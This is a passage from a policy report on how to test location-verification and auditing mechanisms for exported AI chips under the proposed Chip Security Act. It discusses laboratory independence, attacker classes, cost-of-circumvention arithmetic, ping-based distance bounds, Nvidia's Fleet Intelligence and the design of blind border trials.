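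The independence conditions are more useful as a model. A laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and run the tests there. No company from China or another arms-embargoed country can control it. It cannot have a financial stake in any party to the sale or benefit from the export beyond its fee. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds a replacement.

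These conditions leave one conflict of interest, because the exporter chooses and pays the laboratory, and a laboratory that finds problems may lose the next contract. The rule also sets no common test procedure, so two laboratories could reach different results on the same chip. It may be some time before anyone learns how well the system works because, according to Eastland, Nvidia has told investors that it has stopped selling H200s under licence.

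A security test would need a different schedule from a performance test. Checking the performance of every shipment makes sense because a dishonest exporter could change the contents. But a firmware flaw affects every chip that runs that firmware, so one thorough evaluation of each chip model, repeated after important firmware updates, would reveal more than a quick look at every shipment. Burga likewise proposes certifying security features once per model.

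### What testers need from the manufacturer

A team can learn a good deal by buying chips and attacking them without help, as a smuggler would. Burga's figure of $42.5 million for 1,700 H100s works out at $25,000 each, so 40 chips would cost about $1 million. But if the team fails after two months, this may only show that two months was not enough. A better-funded attacker could spend a year on the same chip, or bribe an engineer for the design. Testers can save much of that time if the manufacturer provides:

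- sample chips, including spares, because physical attacks often destroy them, and a few engineering samples with debugging functions unlocked;
- the firmware's source code, with the tools to build it;
- design documents for the circuits that store the key and check the firmware;
- procedures for handling keys, including who creates them, who could copy them and who can approve a firmware update; and
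- permission to publish the results, agreed before the work begins.

Source code is only useful to testers if the chips run that same code. From 2010, the Chinese company Huawei paid for a centre in Oxfordshire where security-cleared staff examined the equipment it sold to British telecoms companies. In 2018, the centre's oversight board, chaired by the head of the NCSC, warned that it could not be confident that the source code under review matched the software in British networks. Chip testers should therefore build the firmware from the source code themselves and compare it with a copy taken from a chip that an ordinary customer bought.

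Testers do not need the secret keys of chips already in use, and giving them copies would create another place where the keys could be stolen. The manufacturer can instead load test keys into the samples by its normal process and let the testers watch.

### Three routes to access

The quickest route is a voluntary agreement like CAISI's. The manufacturer's engineers can explain the design, and nobody has to go to court. But the company can refuse, delay or offer only the version it expects to do well. It might also insist on approving the report, which would make a favourable result hard to believe. A government negotiator has some leverage, because a manufacturer would look evasive if it called the technology untested while refusing to let anyone test it.

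A licence condition gives the government more control. BIS could refuse to consider licence applications for certain exports until an approved laboratory had received the chips and documents it needed. BIS can move quickly, since export-control law allowed it to issue the final H200 rule without first asking for public comments. But the condition would bind only companies that wanted those licences.

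Burga would use a reward instead. Each foreign buyer in certain higher-risk countries could receive up to 200 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, or up to 1,700 if the chips had certified security features. Manufacturers would have to prove to BIS that the features worked. Burga designed this around the export rules of January 2025, so the numbers may no longer fit, but the incentive could work under other rules. Manufacturers will naturally choose the most flattering evidence, so BIS would need the right to have somebody else repeat the tests.

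Congress could also add a clause requiring manufacturers of covered chips to supply samples, source code and documents to a team that NIST selects, with a deadline and a penalty for refusing. The June text has no such requirement. The clause would treat competing manufacturers equally and stop any of them from withdrawing halfway through. But it would come too late for testing that should start before enactment, so officials could begin under a voluntary agreement and keep the legal requirement as a fallback.

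Manufacturers have good reason to worry about trade secrets, since a leaked design could help competitors and attackers. Under existing law, federal employees can face criminal charges for disclosing trade secrets without authorisation, and public-records law exempts confidential business information from disclosure. Federal laboratories can also sign cooperative research agreements that protect a partner's secrets. Staff at private laboratories would need contracts that impose similar duties. For the most sensitive material, testers could work in a locked room at the manufacturer's premises and take away only notes that had been checked for secrets.

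The public needs much less detail than the testers do. A published report should state which chip and firmware version the team tested, what access it had, how long it worked, what the attack cost and whether it succeeded. Instructions for repeating the attack can go in a confidential annex. Security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Under the June timetable, a team that followed this practice would have to tell the manufacturer by day 120 to publish by day 210, when the Secretary's report is due. If the team found the flaw later, the Secretary could still tell Congress in confidence.

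### Who has a stake in the result

Nvidia knows more about its chips than any outside tester, but it also has the most to lose from an unfavourable result. A costly mandate could hurt its sales, while a rule built around its own location tool could give it an advantage over competitors. It announced its expanded export-control programmes in the week that its chief executive was due to testify to Congress (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). The timing is a reason to want somebody else to check the programmes, though it is little evidence of whether they work.

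The same concern applies to the landmark servers. Nvidia runs the servers that its location feature relies on, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Avellar and Grunewald would also have chip manufacturers set up the servers, although they warn that anyone who gained control of one could falsify its measurements. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) recommends that a third party certified by BIS run them instead, to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET's arrangement seems safer, because a manufacturer that ran the servers would be deciding whether to report its own customers. An evaluation that covers only the chips would leave the servers untested, whoever runs them.

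Companies that sell location services have the opposite incentive. In February 2026, the location-technology company GeoComply and the advocacy group American Security Fund published a paper urging Congress to pass the Chip Security Act. They describe the chip's secret key as "unextractable" and argue that nobody can make a chip appear closer to a server than it is. The second claim depends on the first, since a copied key would defeat the timing check. Both claims may hold against most smugglers, but a test should try to disprove them.

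Advocacy groups may want a particular answer even if they have no product to sell. The CAIS Action Fund, which has no connection with CAISI, supports the bill and cites the H100 prototypes. It also complains of a catch-22, in which trade associations oppose deployment until the technology has been validated globally. That criticism is fair, since nobody can test the technology worldwide without deploying it worldwide. Researchers who broadly favour location checks also differ in emphasis. Avellar and Grunewald rate delay-based verification as highly effective, while CSET believes the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

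BIS would also have a stake in the results once the Secretary had recommended a mechanism to Congress, because evidence that the mechanism was easy to fool would be embarrassing. NIST answers to the same Secretary, so it could come under pressure. Congress could reduce that pressure by having NIST send it the technical findings directly, without edits from BIS. NIST should also choose and pay the attackers, publish the test plan before anyone knows the results, and let manufacturers respond to the findings but not veto them.

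### Accredited export auditors

Testing a mechanism in a laboratory is a different job from checking which chips are in a particular data centre. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could accredit private auditors to check data centres, because it has too few staff to inspect every site itself. No such accreditation system exists yet. Under their proposal, BIS, exporters and accredited auditors could share the work, and on-site inspections would be reserved mainly for high-risk exports.

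Before an inspection, the data centre would send the auditor its export licence, a list of serial numbers and a map of its server racks. The auditor would then check a random sample of chips, confirm that the equipment works, photograph it and file a report with BIS. For a cheaper check, staff could carry a camera through the building while the auditor gave them unpredictable instructions, such as to open a certain rack. The auditor could also pick a few serial numbers at random and require the owner to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours.

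These checks also need testing. American prosecutors allege that in one smuggling scheme, a defendant posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm while inspectors looked at replica servers. Checking serial-number stickers would not have exposed the replicas, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend obtaining a signed attestation from a powered-on chip where a stronger check is necessary. That audit relies on the same secret key as a ping-based check, so a stolen key could defeat both.

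Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the version of the bill approved by the House Foreign Affairs Committee calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be unannounced. An owner who knows the date can move chips in or out beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the practical point is sound, and BIS could address it by requiring short-notice visits in its rule.

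Accreditation alone would not stop auditors from pleasing the companies that pay them. When Esther Duflo and other economists studied pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, they assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors became much less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit. BIS could copy this by collecting fees from exporters and assigning the auditors itself. It could also test the auditors before relying on them by asking a few cooperative data centres to hide replica servers among the real ones and counting how many the auditors find.

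## Setting the claims, the attackers and the pass marks

The Chip Security Act sets no numerical threshold for "reliable verification" or "significant confidence", so no test could show that a mechanism had failed to meet either standard. Supporters' technical claims can be just as hard to test. The Foundation for American Innovation puts the median error of ping-based checks at about 60 miles and concludes that they would identify the right country almost every time. But the median shows only that half the errors are smaller than 60 miles. It doesn't show how often a check would catch a chip that had crossed a border, how soon it would do so, or what would happen if the owner interfered.

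### A claim that can fail

A test could disprove this version of the claim: "If someone moves a chip out of the permitted country, the system will flag it within 30 days with a probability of at least 95 per cent." A tester can move some chips, wait 30 days and count how many the system flags. American testers could not realistically send controlled chips to China, but they could treat another country as forbidden during the trial.

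The 95 per cent is a detection rate, the share of diverted chips that the system flags. Officials could easily confuse it with the chance that a chip which passes the check is where it should be. Suppose smugglers have diverted 3 per cent of a group of chips, which is Epoch AI's median estimate for the world's stock. A system that cleared every chip would detect none of the diverted ones, yet 97 per cent of the chips it cleared would be where they should be, and someone might call that "significant confidence". The evaluator should therefore translate "significant confidence" into a detection rate.

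Proving a high detection rate takes more trials than a typical demonstration includes. If the true rate were 95 per cent, 59 detections in a row would happen only about one time in 20, so a team needs 59 straight detections to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is at least 95 per cent. A single miss raises the requirement to 93 trials. The trials also have to differ, because 59 chips in one rack behind one internet connection amount to little more than a single trial.

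A system could detect every diverted chip by flagging all chips, so the claim also needs a limit on false alarms, such as one per 1,000 correctly located chips per year. The right limit depends on how many chips are in use and how many alarms BIS can investigate.

The 30 days could start when the chip crosses the border, when someone switches it on or when it last passes a check. The choice matters because smugglers can move quickly. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2026 announcement, alleges that one group sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China between late April and mid-May 2025. A system that took the full 30 days would have flagged nothing until the last of those servers had left, though it might have stopped later orders.

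Testers should measure how often repeated checks catch a diverted chip over the whole period, rather than calculate it from the detection rate of a single check. If a daily check had a 10 per cent chance of catching a diverted chip, 30 independent checks would catch it about 96 per cent of the time. The real figure would be lower, because a trick that fools the check on the first day will probably still work on the thirtieth.

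### Chips that do not answer

Coverage is the share of chips that the system can check. Avellar and Grunewald note that ping-based checks begin only once a chip is installed and networked, so they can't detect diversion during shipping or storage. Installed chips may also fail to respond for innocent reasons. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once and that some data centres have no outside connection.

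Leaving silent chips out of the results would make a mechanism look much better than it is. If the mechanism flags 95 per cent of the diverted chips that answer, but only 60 per cent of diverted chips answer, it detects 57 per cent of all diverted chips. The real figure could be lower, because a smuggler can choose to keep a chip offline. Testers should therefore report how many chips in each group were confirmed, flagged and unconfirmed. The rule can then set a date after which an unconfirmed chip needs a physical check.

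Testers also need a complete list of chips to calculate coverage. The U.S. House text of June 2026 would let the Secretary of Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply it. Without such a list, nobody would notice a chip that had never joined the system. International nuclear inspectors had a similar problem in Iraq, where they failed to detect a secret weapons programme. Avellar and Grunewald attribute the failure partly to a heavy reliance on inspecting particular facilities.

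A fuller claim might read: "Of all listed chips that someone moves to a destination of concern, the system flags at least 95 per cent within 30 days of their last successful check, including chips that are switched off or offline. It wrongly flags no more than one chip in 1,000 per year." This claim still needs to specify the attacker, because a mechanism that easily catches a careless reseller might miss a skilled engineer every time.

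### Three classes of attacker

| Attacker | Access to the chip | Resources | Likely methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller | Days or weeks, usually before installation | Shipping contacts and a buyer's money, but little technical skill | False papers, new labels, shell companies |
| Data-centre operator | Years, with control of the machine and its network | Engineers, spare chips and perhaps millions of dollars | Altered software, rerouted signals, keeping chips offline |
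| State | As long as it needs | Specialist laboratories, spies and little need for profit | Extracting keys, recruiting insiders, taking over a landmark server |

A reseller with no money of its own may have rich backers. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia chips through a company that a US attorney described as having "virtually no assets or resources". According to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), he paid for the scheme with more than $50 million in transfers from people and companies tied to China. An evaluator who looked only at Hsu's company would have underestimated how much it could spend to defeat a location check.

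His methods were still simple. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* describes a vacant office suite, a fake address and shipping papers that listed the chips as "Computer Servers". In a separate case, prosecutors charged a New York man with hiring workers to replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". A new label might fool a customs officer, but it would not change the secret key inside the chip, so a working location check should defeat relabelling.

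Attackers in any of the three classes may also have help from an insider. A manufacturer's employee might reveal a design, and a data centre employee might warn the owner about an inspection. Testers can treat this help as extra access and run the same attack with and without it.

### When the owner is the attacker

Ordinary server security is designed for owners who want to keep attackers out, and who will lock the building, install updates and investigate anything suspicious. With a smuggled chip, the owner is the attacker, and can open the machine without setting off an alarm, practise on spare chips and try again after every failure. The owner also controls the chip's power and internet connection, and can refuse updates.

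An export-control check therefore has to work in a building where nobody can be relied on to protect it. The landmark server can reject a chip that reports outdated firmware, but it can't detect whether someone has opened the case. A product that protects a cloud customer's data from hackers may have passed demanding tests without anyone checking whether it could resist attacks by its own operator. Testers should check which attacks a product's security certificate covers.

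### Replica servers in a warehouse

Physical possession also helps an owner deceive human inspectors, as the Super Micro case shows. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert servers to China: Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the American server manufacturer Super Micro; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. The company is not a defendant, as Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) notes.

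According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their final user. A logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. When the manufacturer came to audit the purchases in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. They allegedly reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection.

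Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw denies the charges. The Justice Department described Chang as a fugitive in its March announcement.

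If the allegations are true, the August audit failed because its threat model was too narrow. Counting boxes and reading serial numbers can catch a clerical error or a careless thief, but this auditor was dealing with people who had time to prepare, genuine-looking labels and help from senior people inside the manufacturer. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors also examine labels for signs of tampering.

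An audit can have a testable claim too. Suppose an auditor picks servers at random from the full list, connects each one to power and asks its chips for a signed attestation. If a tenth of the servers are replicas, checking 29 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If all of them are replicas, checking one server is enough to find one. This assumes that the owner can't influence the choice or swap servers during the visit, and a trial should test both assumptions.

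A ping-based check alone might not have exposed the alleged scheme, because the servers were supposedly in storage, where real servers would not have responded either. The rule would have needed a limit on how long chips could stay in storage, or a requirement to switch on a random sample.

### What it costs to defeat the check

Almost any mechanism will fail against an attacker with enough time and money, so showing that someone can fool one chip proves little. Estimating the time and money needed to fool many chips is more informative.

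Suppose a team needs $2 million to develop an attack and $500 to use it on each chip, and a smuggler makes $10,000 profit per chip before paying for the attack. All three figures are illustrative, and the true profit is probably the hardest to find out. The attack's cost per chip is $2 million divided by the number of chips attacked, plus $500.

| Chips smuggled | Cost of the attack per chip | Profit or loss per chip | Total profit or loss |
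|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | $20,500 | –$10,500 | –$1.05 million |
| 1,000 | $2,500 | $7,500 | $7.5 million |
| 10,000 | $700 | $9,300 | $93 million |

The smuggler breaks even at 211 chips, or about 27 eight-chip servers. Hsu bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of chips. At Burga's figure of $25,000 per H100, that would be about 6,400 chips, though some were more expensive H200s. So a shell company in a vacant office could have afforded an attack that looks far too expensive for a small reseller.

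Making the attack more expensive to develop would do little to deter a large-scale smuggler. If development cost $20 million instead of $2 million, a smuggler with 10,000 chips would still pay only $2,500 per chip. But if each chip required more than $10,000 of work, the attack would lose money at any scale. A flaw that anyone can exploit by copying a program is therefore much more serious than one that requires a specialist to open every chip, even if the second flaw is cheaper to exploit the first time.

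A red team, the people authorised to attack the mechanism, should measure the cost of developing an attack separately from the cost of repeating it. The team's spending up to its first success gives an estimate of the development cost. To estimate the cost of repeating the attack, the team should give its instructions to less experienced staff, have them attack another 20 chips, and record the time, equipment and failures. Failures can cost more than wages. If an attack ruins one chip in ten and each chip costs $25,000, the losses add almost $2,800 to the cost of each success.

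The result depends on several things that a laboratory can't control:

- **Sharing:** One group could develop the attack and sell it to others. Spread over the 480,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in 2025, the $2 million would add about $4 per chip.
- **Repairs:** The manufacturer might fix the flaw. If it did so before the smuggler had moved 211 chips, the smuggler would lose money and have to pay for a new attack.
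- **Profit:** At $30,000 per chip, the smuggler would break even at 68 chips. At $2,000, it would take 1,334.

The smuggler could also let the system flag the chips, which would be cheaper. The Act doesn't direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, so a flagged chip in China would probably keep working. The smuggler would risk only the penalties authorities could impose afterwards, such as prison, a fine or the loss of future orders. Someone who can replace one shell company with another may never need to spend the $2 million. A high cost of circumvention therefore deters smuggling only if a flag has serious consequences, and the evaluator should ask BIS what those would be.

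### Deterrence or resistance to states

Advocates and critics of location checks disagree about which attacker a mechanism has to stop. Avellar and Grunewald think a mechanism is useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even if some attackers still succeed. The Foundation for American Innovation agrees, but its argument that attackers would have to fake thousands of locations is persuasive only if each one takes a lot of work, which isn't the case if one program can fake them all, as in the $500 example.

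CSIS describes critics who consider the bill a fragile workaround that underestimates its adversaries. They argue that a state that controls its own networks could fool location checks with proxies or artificial delays. Both tricks only slow a signal down, so they threaten systems that estimate location from typical delays more than systems that rely on the physical limit on signal speed. A state might also steal keys, a much more serious attack.

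Suppose a test finds that false papers, new labels and rerouted signals never fool the check, but that a skilled team with the chips in hand succeeds at the illustrative costs above. The verdict depends on the pass mark:

| Pass mark | Verdict | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A reseller with 100 chips would lose money | Pass | Require pings |
| A network with 10,000 chips would lose money | Fail | Add audits, or redesign the check to raise the cost per chip |
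| A state with the chips in hand could not fool it | Fail, because a weaker attacker already did | Wait for tamper-resistant hardware |

Requiring mechanisms to resist attacks by states would probably rule out every mechanism that could be ready within a year. BIS would then have to rely on existing inspections, which replicas may already have fooled. But with a low pass mark, officials may forget which attackers the test left out and treat a pass as proof of a chip's location.

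The choice should depend on what a pass allows. If a location check only supplements existing licences and inspections, deterring ordinary smugglers is a reasonable standard, since a missed chip would probably have escaped notice anyway. The standard should be much higher if the government relaxes export limits for chips with the check, as the June text asks the Secretary to consider. More chips would then go to risky places because officials trusted the mechanism. An international agreement on AI would need the highest standard, because the party with a reason to cheat would be a state.

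The Secretary and Congress should choose the pass mark, not the laboratory. The Secretary should publish it with the test plan. The testers should still report the development cost and the cost per chip, so that readers who prefer a different pass mark can apply it.

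## Measuring how well signal delay verifies location

Before anyone pays a red team to attack a ping-based check, testers need to know how accurately it locates a chip whose operator isn't trying to cheat. They can calculate part of this from physics, but the rest depends on internet routes and how fast the chip replies, which have to be measured. Researchers have published such measurements for ordinary internet servers, but hardly any for AI chips.

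### The distance bound

Since light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond and the signal makes the journey twice, the landmark server can calculate:

*maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds*

A reply that takes 3 milliseconds must have come from within 300 kilometres. This holds whatever route the signal takes out and back, because each leg is at least as long as the straight line between server and chip. Congestion can only add time, so the quickest of several attempts gives the tightest limit on the distance. IAPS suggests about 20 pings per server.

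The formula assumes that the signal travels through fibre. Radio signals in air travel at almost 300 kilometres per millisecond, which is why some financial traders pay for microwave links between exchanges. To hold for any type of link, the bound must allow 150 kilometres per millisecond of round-trip time instead of 100.

### Three servers and a border

Suppose a border runs east to west, and chips may not go north of it. A chip sits in a data centre 100 kilometres south of the border. Three landmark servers are each 200 kilometres from the chip, one due west, one due east and one due south. The western and eastern servers are therefore 100 kilometres from the border, and the southern one is 300 kilometres from it.

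Each reply places the chip inside a circle around one server, so the chip must be where all three circles overlap. The check succeeds if the whole overlap lies south of the border.

With perfectly straight cables and an instant reply, the three circles would meet at a single point, the data centre. But real cables take detours, and the chip needs time to compute its answer. Both make the circles larger:

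| Cable route | Computing time | Round trip | Radius of each circle | Northern edge of the overlap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Straight | 0 ms | 2.0 ms | 200 km | 100 km south of the border |
| 10% longer | 0.1 ms | 2.3 ms | 230 km | 70 km south of the border |
| 50% longer | 0.5 ms | 3.5 ms | 350 km | 50 km north of the border |

The chip is in the same place in all three rows, but in the last row the check can't rule out that it has crossed the border. If the server used the stricter figure of 150 kilometres per millisecond, the middle row would fail too, because the overlap would reach 45 kilometres past the border.

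In this example, the southern server provides most of the evidence that the chip hasn't crossed the border. It is 300 kilometres from the border, so any reply in under 3 milliseconds proves this on its own. The western and eastern circles extend across the border in every row. IAPS recommends placing servers more densely near the borders of restricted countries, and the geometry here suggests placing them close to the data centre, with the chip between the server and the border.

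More servers can't fully make up for slow replies. A reply's excess is the time added by detours and computing. The nearest point across the border is at most *b* kilometres farther from any server than the chip is, where *b* is the chip's distance from the border. The servers can therefore tell the two places apart only if at least one of them has an excess of less than *b*/100 milliseconds. Kuala Lumpur is well over 1,000 kilometres from China, so the limit there is more than 10 milliseconds. Seoul is only about 50 kilometres from North Korea, which is also under a US arms embargo, so the limit there is about half a millisecond.

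Computing time alone could use up that allowance. If a chip took 5 milliseconds to sign its reply, that delay would add 500 kilometres to the radius of every circle. The server could subtract a standard 5 milliseconds, but an owner who got the chip to sign in 1 millisecond could then hide 400 kilometres of distance. Testers should subtract only the shortest signing time that anyone could achieve.

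Testers should also establish which device the server is timing. IAPS explains that most AI chips can't run the network exchange themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same machine handles it and passes on the chip's signed messages. If that processor answers the timed pings and the AI chip signs a message later, the server has located only the processor.

### Delay added on purpose

Deliberately delaying the chip's reply enlarges the circles of possible locations, but they still contain its true position. Smugglers can therefore use delay to make a chip in a forbidden country hard to locate, but not to prove that it is somewhere else. This holds only if the reply comes from the genuine chip, not from a computer using its stolen identity. It also depends on officials treating a chip's location as unconfirmed when the result is inconclusive. If they gave chips with slow connections the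 benefit of the doubt, smugglers would add delay.

Many geolocation systems give up this guarantee in exchange for a more precise answer. In the method that IAPS favours, landmark servers ping each other over known distances. The method then plots distance against delay, draws a curve above about 95 per cent of the observations, and uses it to convert a chip's delay into a maximum distance. The resulting circles are smaller, so the system can settle more cases. But about 5 per cent of the observations lie above the curve, so a chip at its declared location will sometimes fall outside a circle. With three servers and independent errors, at least one circle would exclude the chip's true position about 14 per cent of the time. The full method tolerates some bad measurements, so its final error rate could be lower.

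The curve also makes the system vulnerable to the private-fibre trick. Suppose the system converts each millisecond of round-trip time into 60 kilometres. It would then place a chip that replies in 10 milliseconds within 600 kilometres, but a chip on a straight private fibre could reply that quickly from 1,000 kilometres away. IAPS considers such attacks expensive and thinks that other checks, such as tracing the route, might detect them.

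Some systems pick the single point that best fits all the delays, and an owner could mislead them just by adding delay. For example, an owner north of the border could slow only the replies to northern servers, which would push the estimate south. Testers should keep every raw timing so that they can compare the strict bound with the more precise methods on the same data.

### Where the accuracy figures come from

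In its plan for a verification system, IAPS attributes the claim of a "median error under 100km" to VerLoc, a system that Katharina Kohls and Claudia Diaz described in 2022 for locating members of decentralised computer networks. IAPS also cites a 2024 paper by Peiyao Sheng and colleagues, which reported similar precision in the United States. Supporters of the Chip Security Act also cite the H100 demonstration. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, calls location verification "proven technology" in *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*.

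| Evidence | What it located | Landmarks | Result | Attackers | Raw data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohls and Diaz | Internet nodes in Europe | 80, from a network of 3,500 nodes | Median error under 100 km | Designed for networks whose members may lie | IAPS gives no link |
| Sheng and colleagues | Internet hosts in the United States | 450 | Similar | Designed to tolerate some dishonest landmarks | IAPS gives no link |
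| H100 demonstration | H100 chips, number not stated | Google Cloud Run servers, number not stated | It worked; no accuracy figure | No attack reported | None found |
| "About 50 miles" | Unknown | Unknown | 80 km | Unknown | None found |

None of this evidence gives an error rate for AI chips. The two academic results show that timing can locate computers in well-connected regions. Internet providers in some countries send domestic traffic through foreign exchanges, as IAPS warns, so the same method could do much worse in parts of Southeast Asia. IAPS's earlier paper put the precision of delay-based methods at 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending largely on the algorithm.

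IAPS also describes the European result in two ways. Its summary gives a median error under 100 kilometres, while a later passage refers to accuracy "within a 100km radius", which readers could take to mean every estimate, not just half of them. Officials need to know the error in the worst 5 per cent or 1 per cent of cases, particularly near a border.

The number of landmarks also matters. Sheng and colleagues used 450 in one country, while IAPS envisages 100 to 500 for the whole world. That network would be much sparser unless officials concentrated the landmarks in a few places. IAPS points to research by Shinyoung Cho and colleagues on choosing landmarks more efficiently, which might reduce the number needed. Still, a trial should use the network that a government would pay for.

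The H100 demonstration shows only that the exchange can run on real AI chips. Transformer doesn't name the people who ran it or describe any attempt to fool it, and Avellar and Grunewald call it "rudimentary". The demonstration's use of Google's servers suggests that a government could rent landmarks instead of building them. But a cloud customer usually knows a rented server's region, not its building. If the server is 30 kilometres from its assumed position, the circle drawn around that position will be off by the same distance.

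The figure of "about 50 miles" has the weakest support. Advocates of location checks cite it, but a brief search found neither its original author nor a test supporting it. The Foundation for American Innovation's figure of about 60 miles is close to 100 kilometres, so it may be the European result converted to miles. If so, the two figures are not independent evidence.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

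Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the only location tool for AI chips known to run on a large scale, and outsiders know little about how it finds a chip. Nvidia presented it in December 2025 as optional software for managing data centres, and stated that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology. Nvidia (2026) made it generally available in May. Customers install a small program, called an agent, on each machine. The agent sends data on power use, temperature, workload, faults and software versions to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can audit it, but that audit would not cover the cloud service.

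Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that its software could indicate which country a chip is in. At the time, it had demonstrated the feature privately but not released it, according to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). The Decoder adds that the software measures delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* describes the accuracy as similar to IP geolocation, which looks up a computer's internet address in a database. IP geolocation usually gets the country right for an honest user, but anyone can defeat it by routing traffic through another country. All three articles draw on the same Reuters report, so they amount to one source.

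Nvidia's public documentation, as of August 2026, describes no such timing. The *Fleet Intelligence* release notes for versions 1.1 to 1.6 list dozens of changes but no delay-based location feature. The closest thing to a location in the instructions is an optional label called the "compute zone", which the operator can overwrite or clear, according to Nvidia's *Usage* guide. Nvidia's *Inventory* page says the service displays whatever label the agent passes on, or "Unassigned" if there is none. If BIS relied on that label alone, an operator could label a machine in Shenzhen "Singapore".

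Nvidia may run an undocumented location check on its own servers, or may have added the feature since August. The agent stores an address for fetching a nonce, a fresh random number of the kind a timed challenge needs. But the nonce could equally be used only to verify the chip's identity and firmware.

Since version 1.5, customers have been able to request inventory reports that carry Nvidia's digital signature. According to Nvidia's *Reports* page, the signature lets a third party verify that the report came from the service and that nobody has altered it. The signature doesn't prove that what the operator entered was true.

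According to Nvidia's *RPM Installation* guide, Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell and newer chips. Its agent supports the previous generation, Hopper, without attestation. The public demonstration of delay-based verification used H100s, which are Hopper chips, so an evaluator can't cite it as evidence that Fleet Intelligence securely locates H100s.

In the autumn of 2026, Nvidia began requiring some customers to use the tool. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud companies in the region learned in early November that they would have to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. At the time, Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software. On 30 November, it extended the requirement to "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the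 United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool will let Nvidia verify the identity and location of chips during BIS inspections. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery.

Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for refusing, given a start date, or explained how it will verify location during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). A penalty would matter because an operator can use a single command to stop the agent from reporting.

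Fleet Intelligence covers 100,000 GPUs, which shows that customers can install it widely, but a brief search found no independent test of how often it names the wrong country. An evaluator could learn a lot in a week by enrolling a few machines at known sites, entering false compute zones on half of them, and asking Nvidia where each machine is. Nvidia should also provide the raw timings and the positions of its servers. If it has no timings to provide, the tool does not yet perform the check described in the press.

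### A blind trial at a border

A government trial should start with a claim to test, such as "the system can tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or Thailand". The testers would treat one country as forbidden and place machines on both sides of the border. A second trial on a European border would show how much the result depends on good networks.

Any system will look good if the test machines are far from the border, so the testers should choose sites at set distances, for example 10, 50 and 200 kilometres on either side. By the rule above, these distances leave at most 0.1, 0.5 and 2 milliseconds of excess delay. The sites should include large cloud data centres, small providers, company networks behind firewalls, and places where domestic traffic is known to leave the country. Each machine should run for at least a week, since congestion varies with the time of day.

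Most of these machines don't need AI chips. An ordinary server can measure the delay on a network route just as well, and the testers can measure the chips' signing time separately and add it. They should place real chips at perhaps 20 of the sites to check that this sum matches the total delay measured there. Putting an H100 at all 3,000 sites would cost $75 million at Burga's figure of $25,000 each.

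The people who judge the results must not know where the machines are. One team would place the machines and keep a list of their locations. A second team would receive only a code number and the raw timings for each machine, and would classify its location as permitted, forbidden or undecided. The second team would submit its answers and the rules it used before the first team revealed the list. Otherwise, engineers could keep adjusting a calibration curve until it gave the right answers. For the same reason, they should calibrate the system on machines that are not in the trial.

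The placement team should then repeat the trial with interference. It could delay all replies, delay only replies to certain servers, and connect a few machines by the fastest private line available. The report should present these results separately, because an average over honest and dishonest machines would not accurately describe either group.

Two kinds of error matter most. The first is a false clearance, in which the system classifies a machine in the forbidden country as being in a permitted location. With the strict bound and genuine replies, this should be impossible, so even one false clearance would point to a mistake in the system, such as a wrong server position or too large a deduction for signing time. The testers should find the cause before continuing. With a calibrated curve, some false clearances are likely, and the trial has to estimate how many. The second error is failing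 to clear a machine that is in a permitted location. This could be common with the strict bound, and its frequency would determine how many chips need an audit instead.

### How many sites are enough

If the system's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 – *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*. So if testers see no failures in *n* trials, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

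| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---:|---:|
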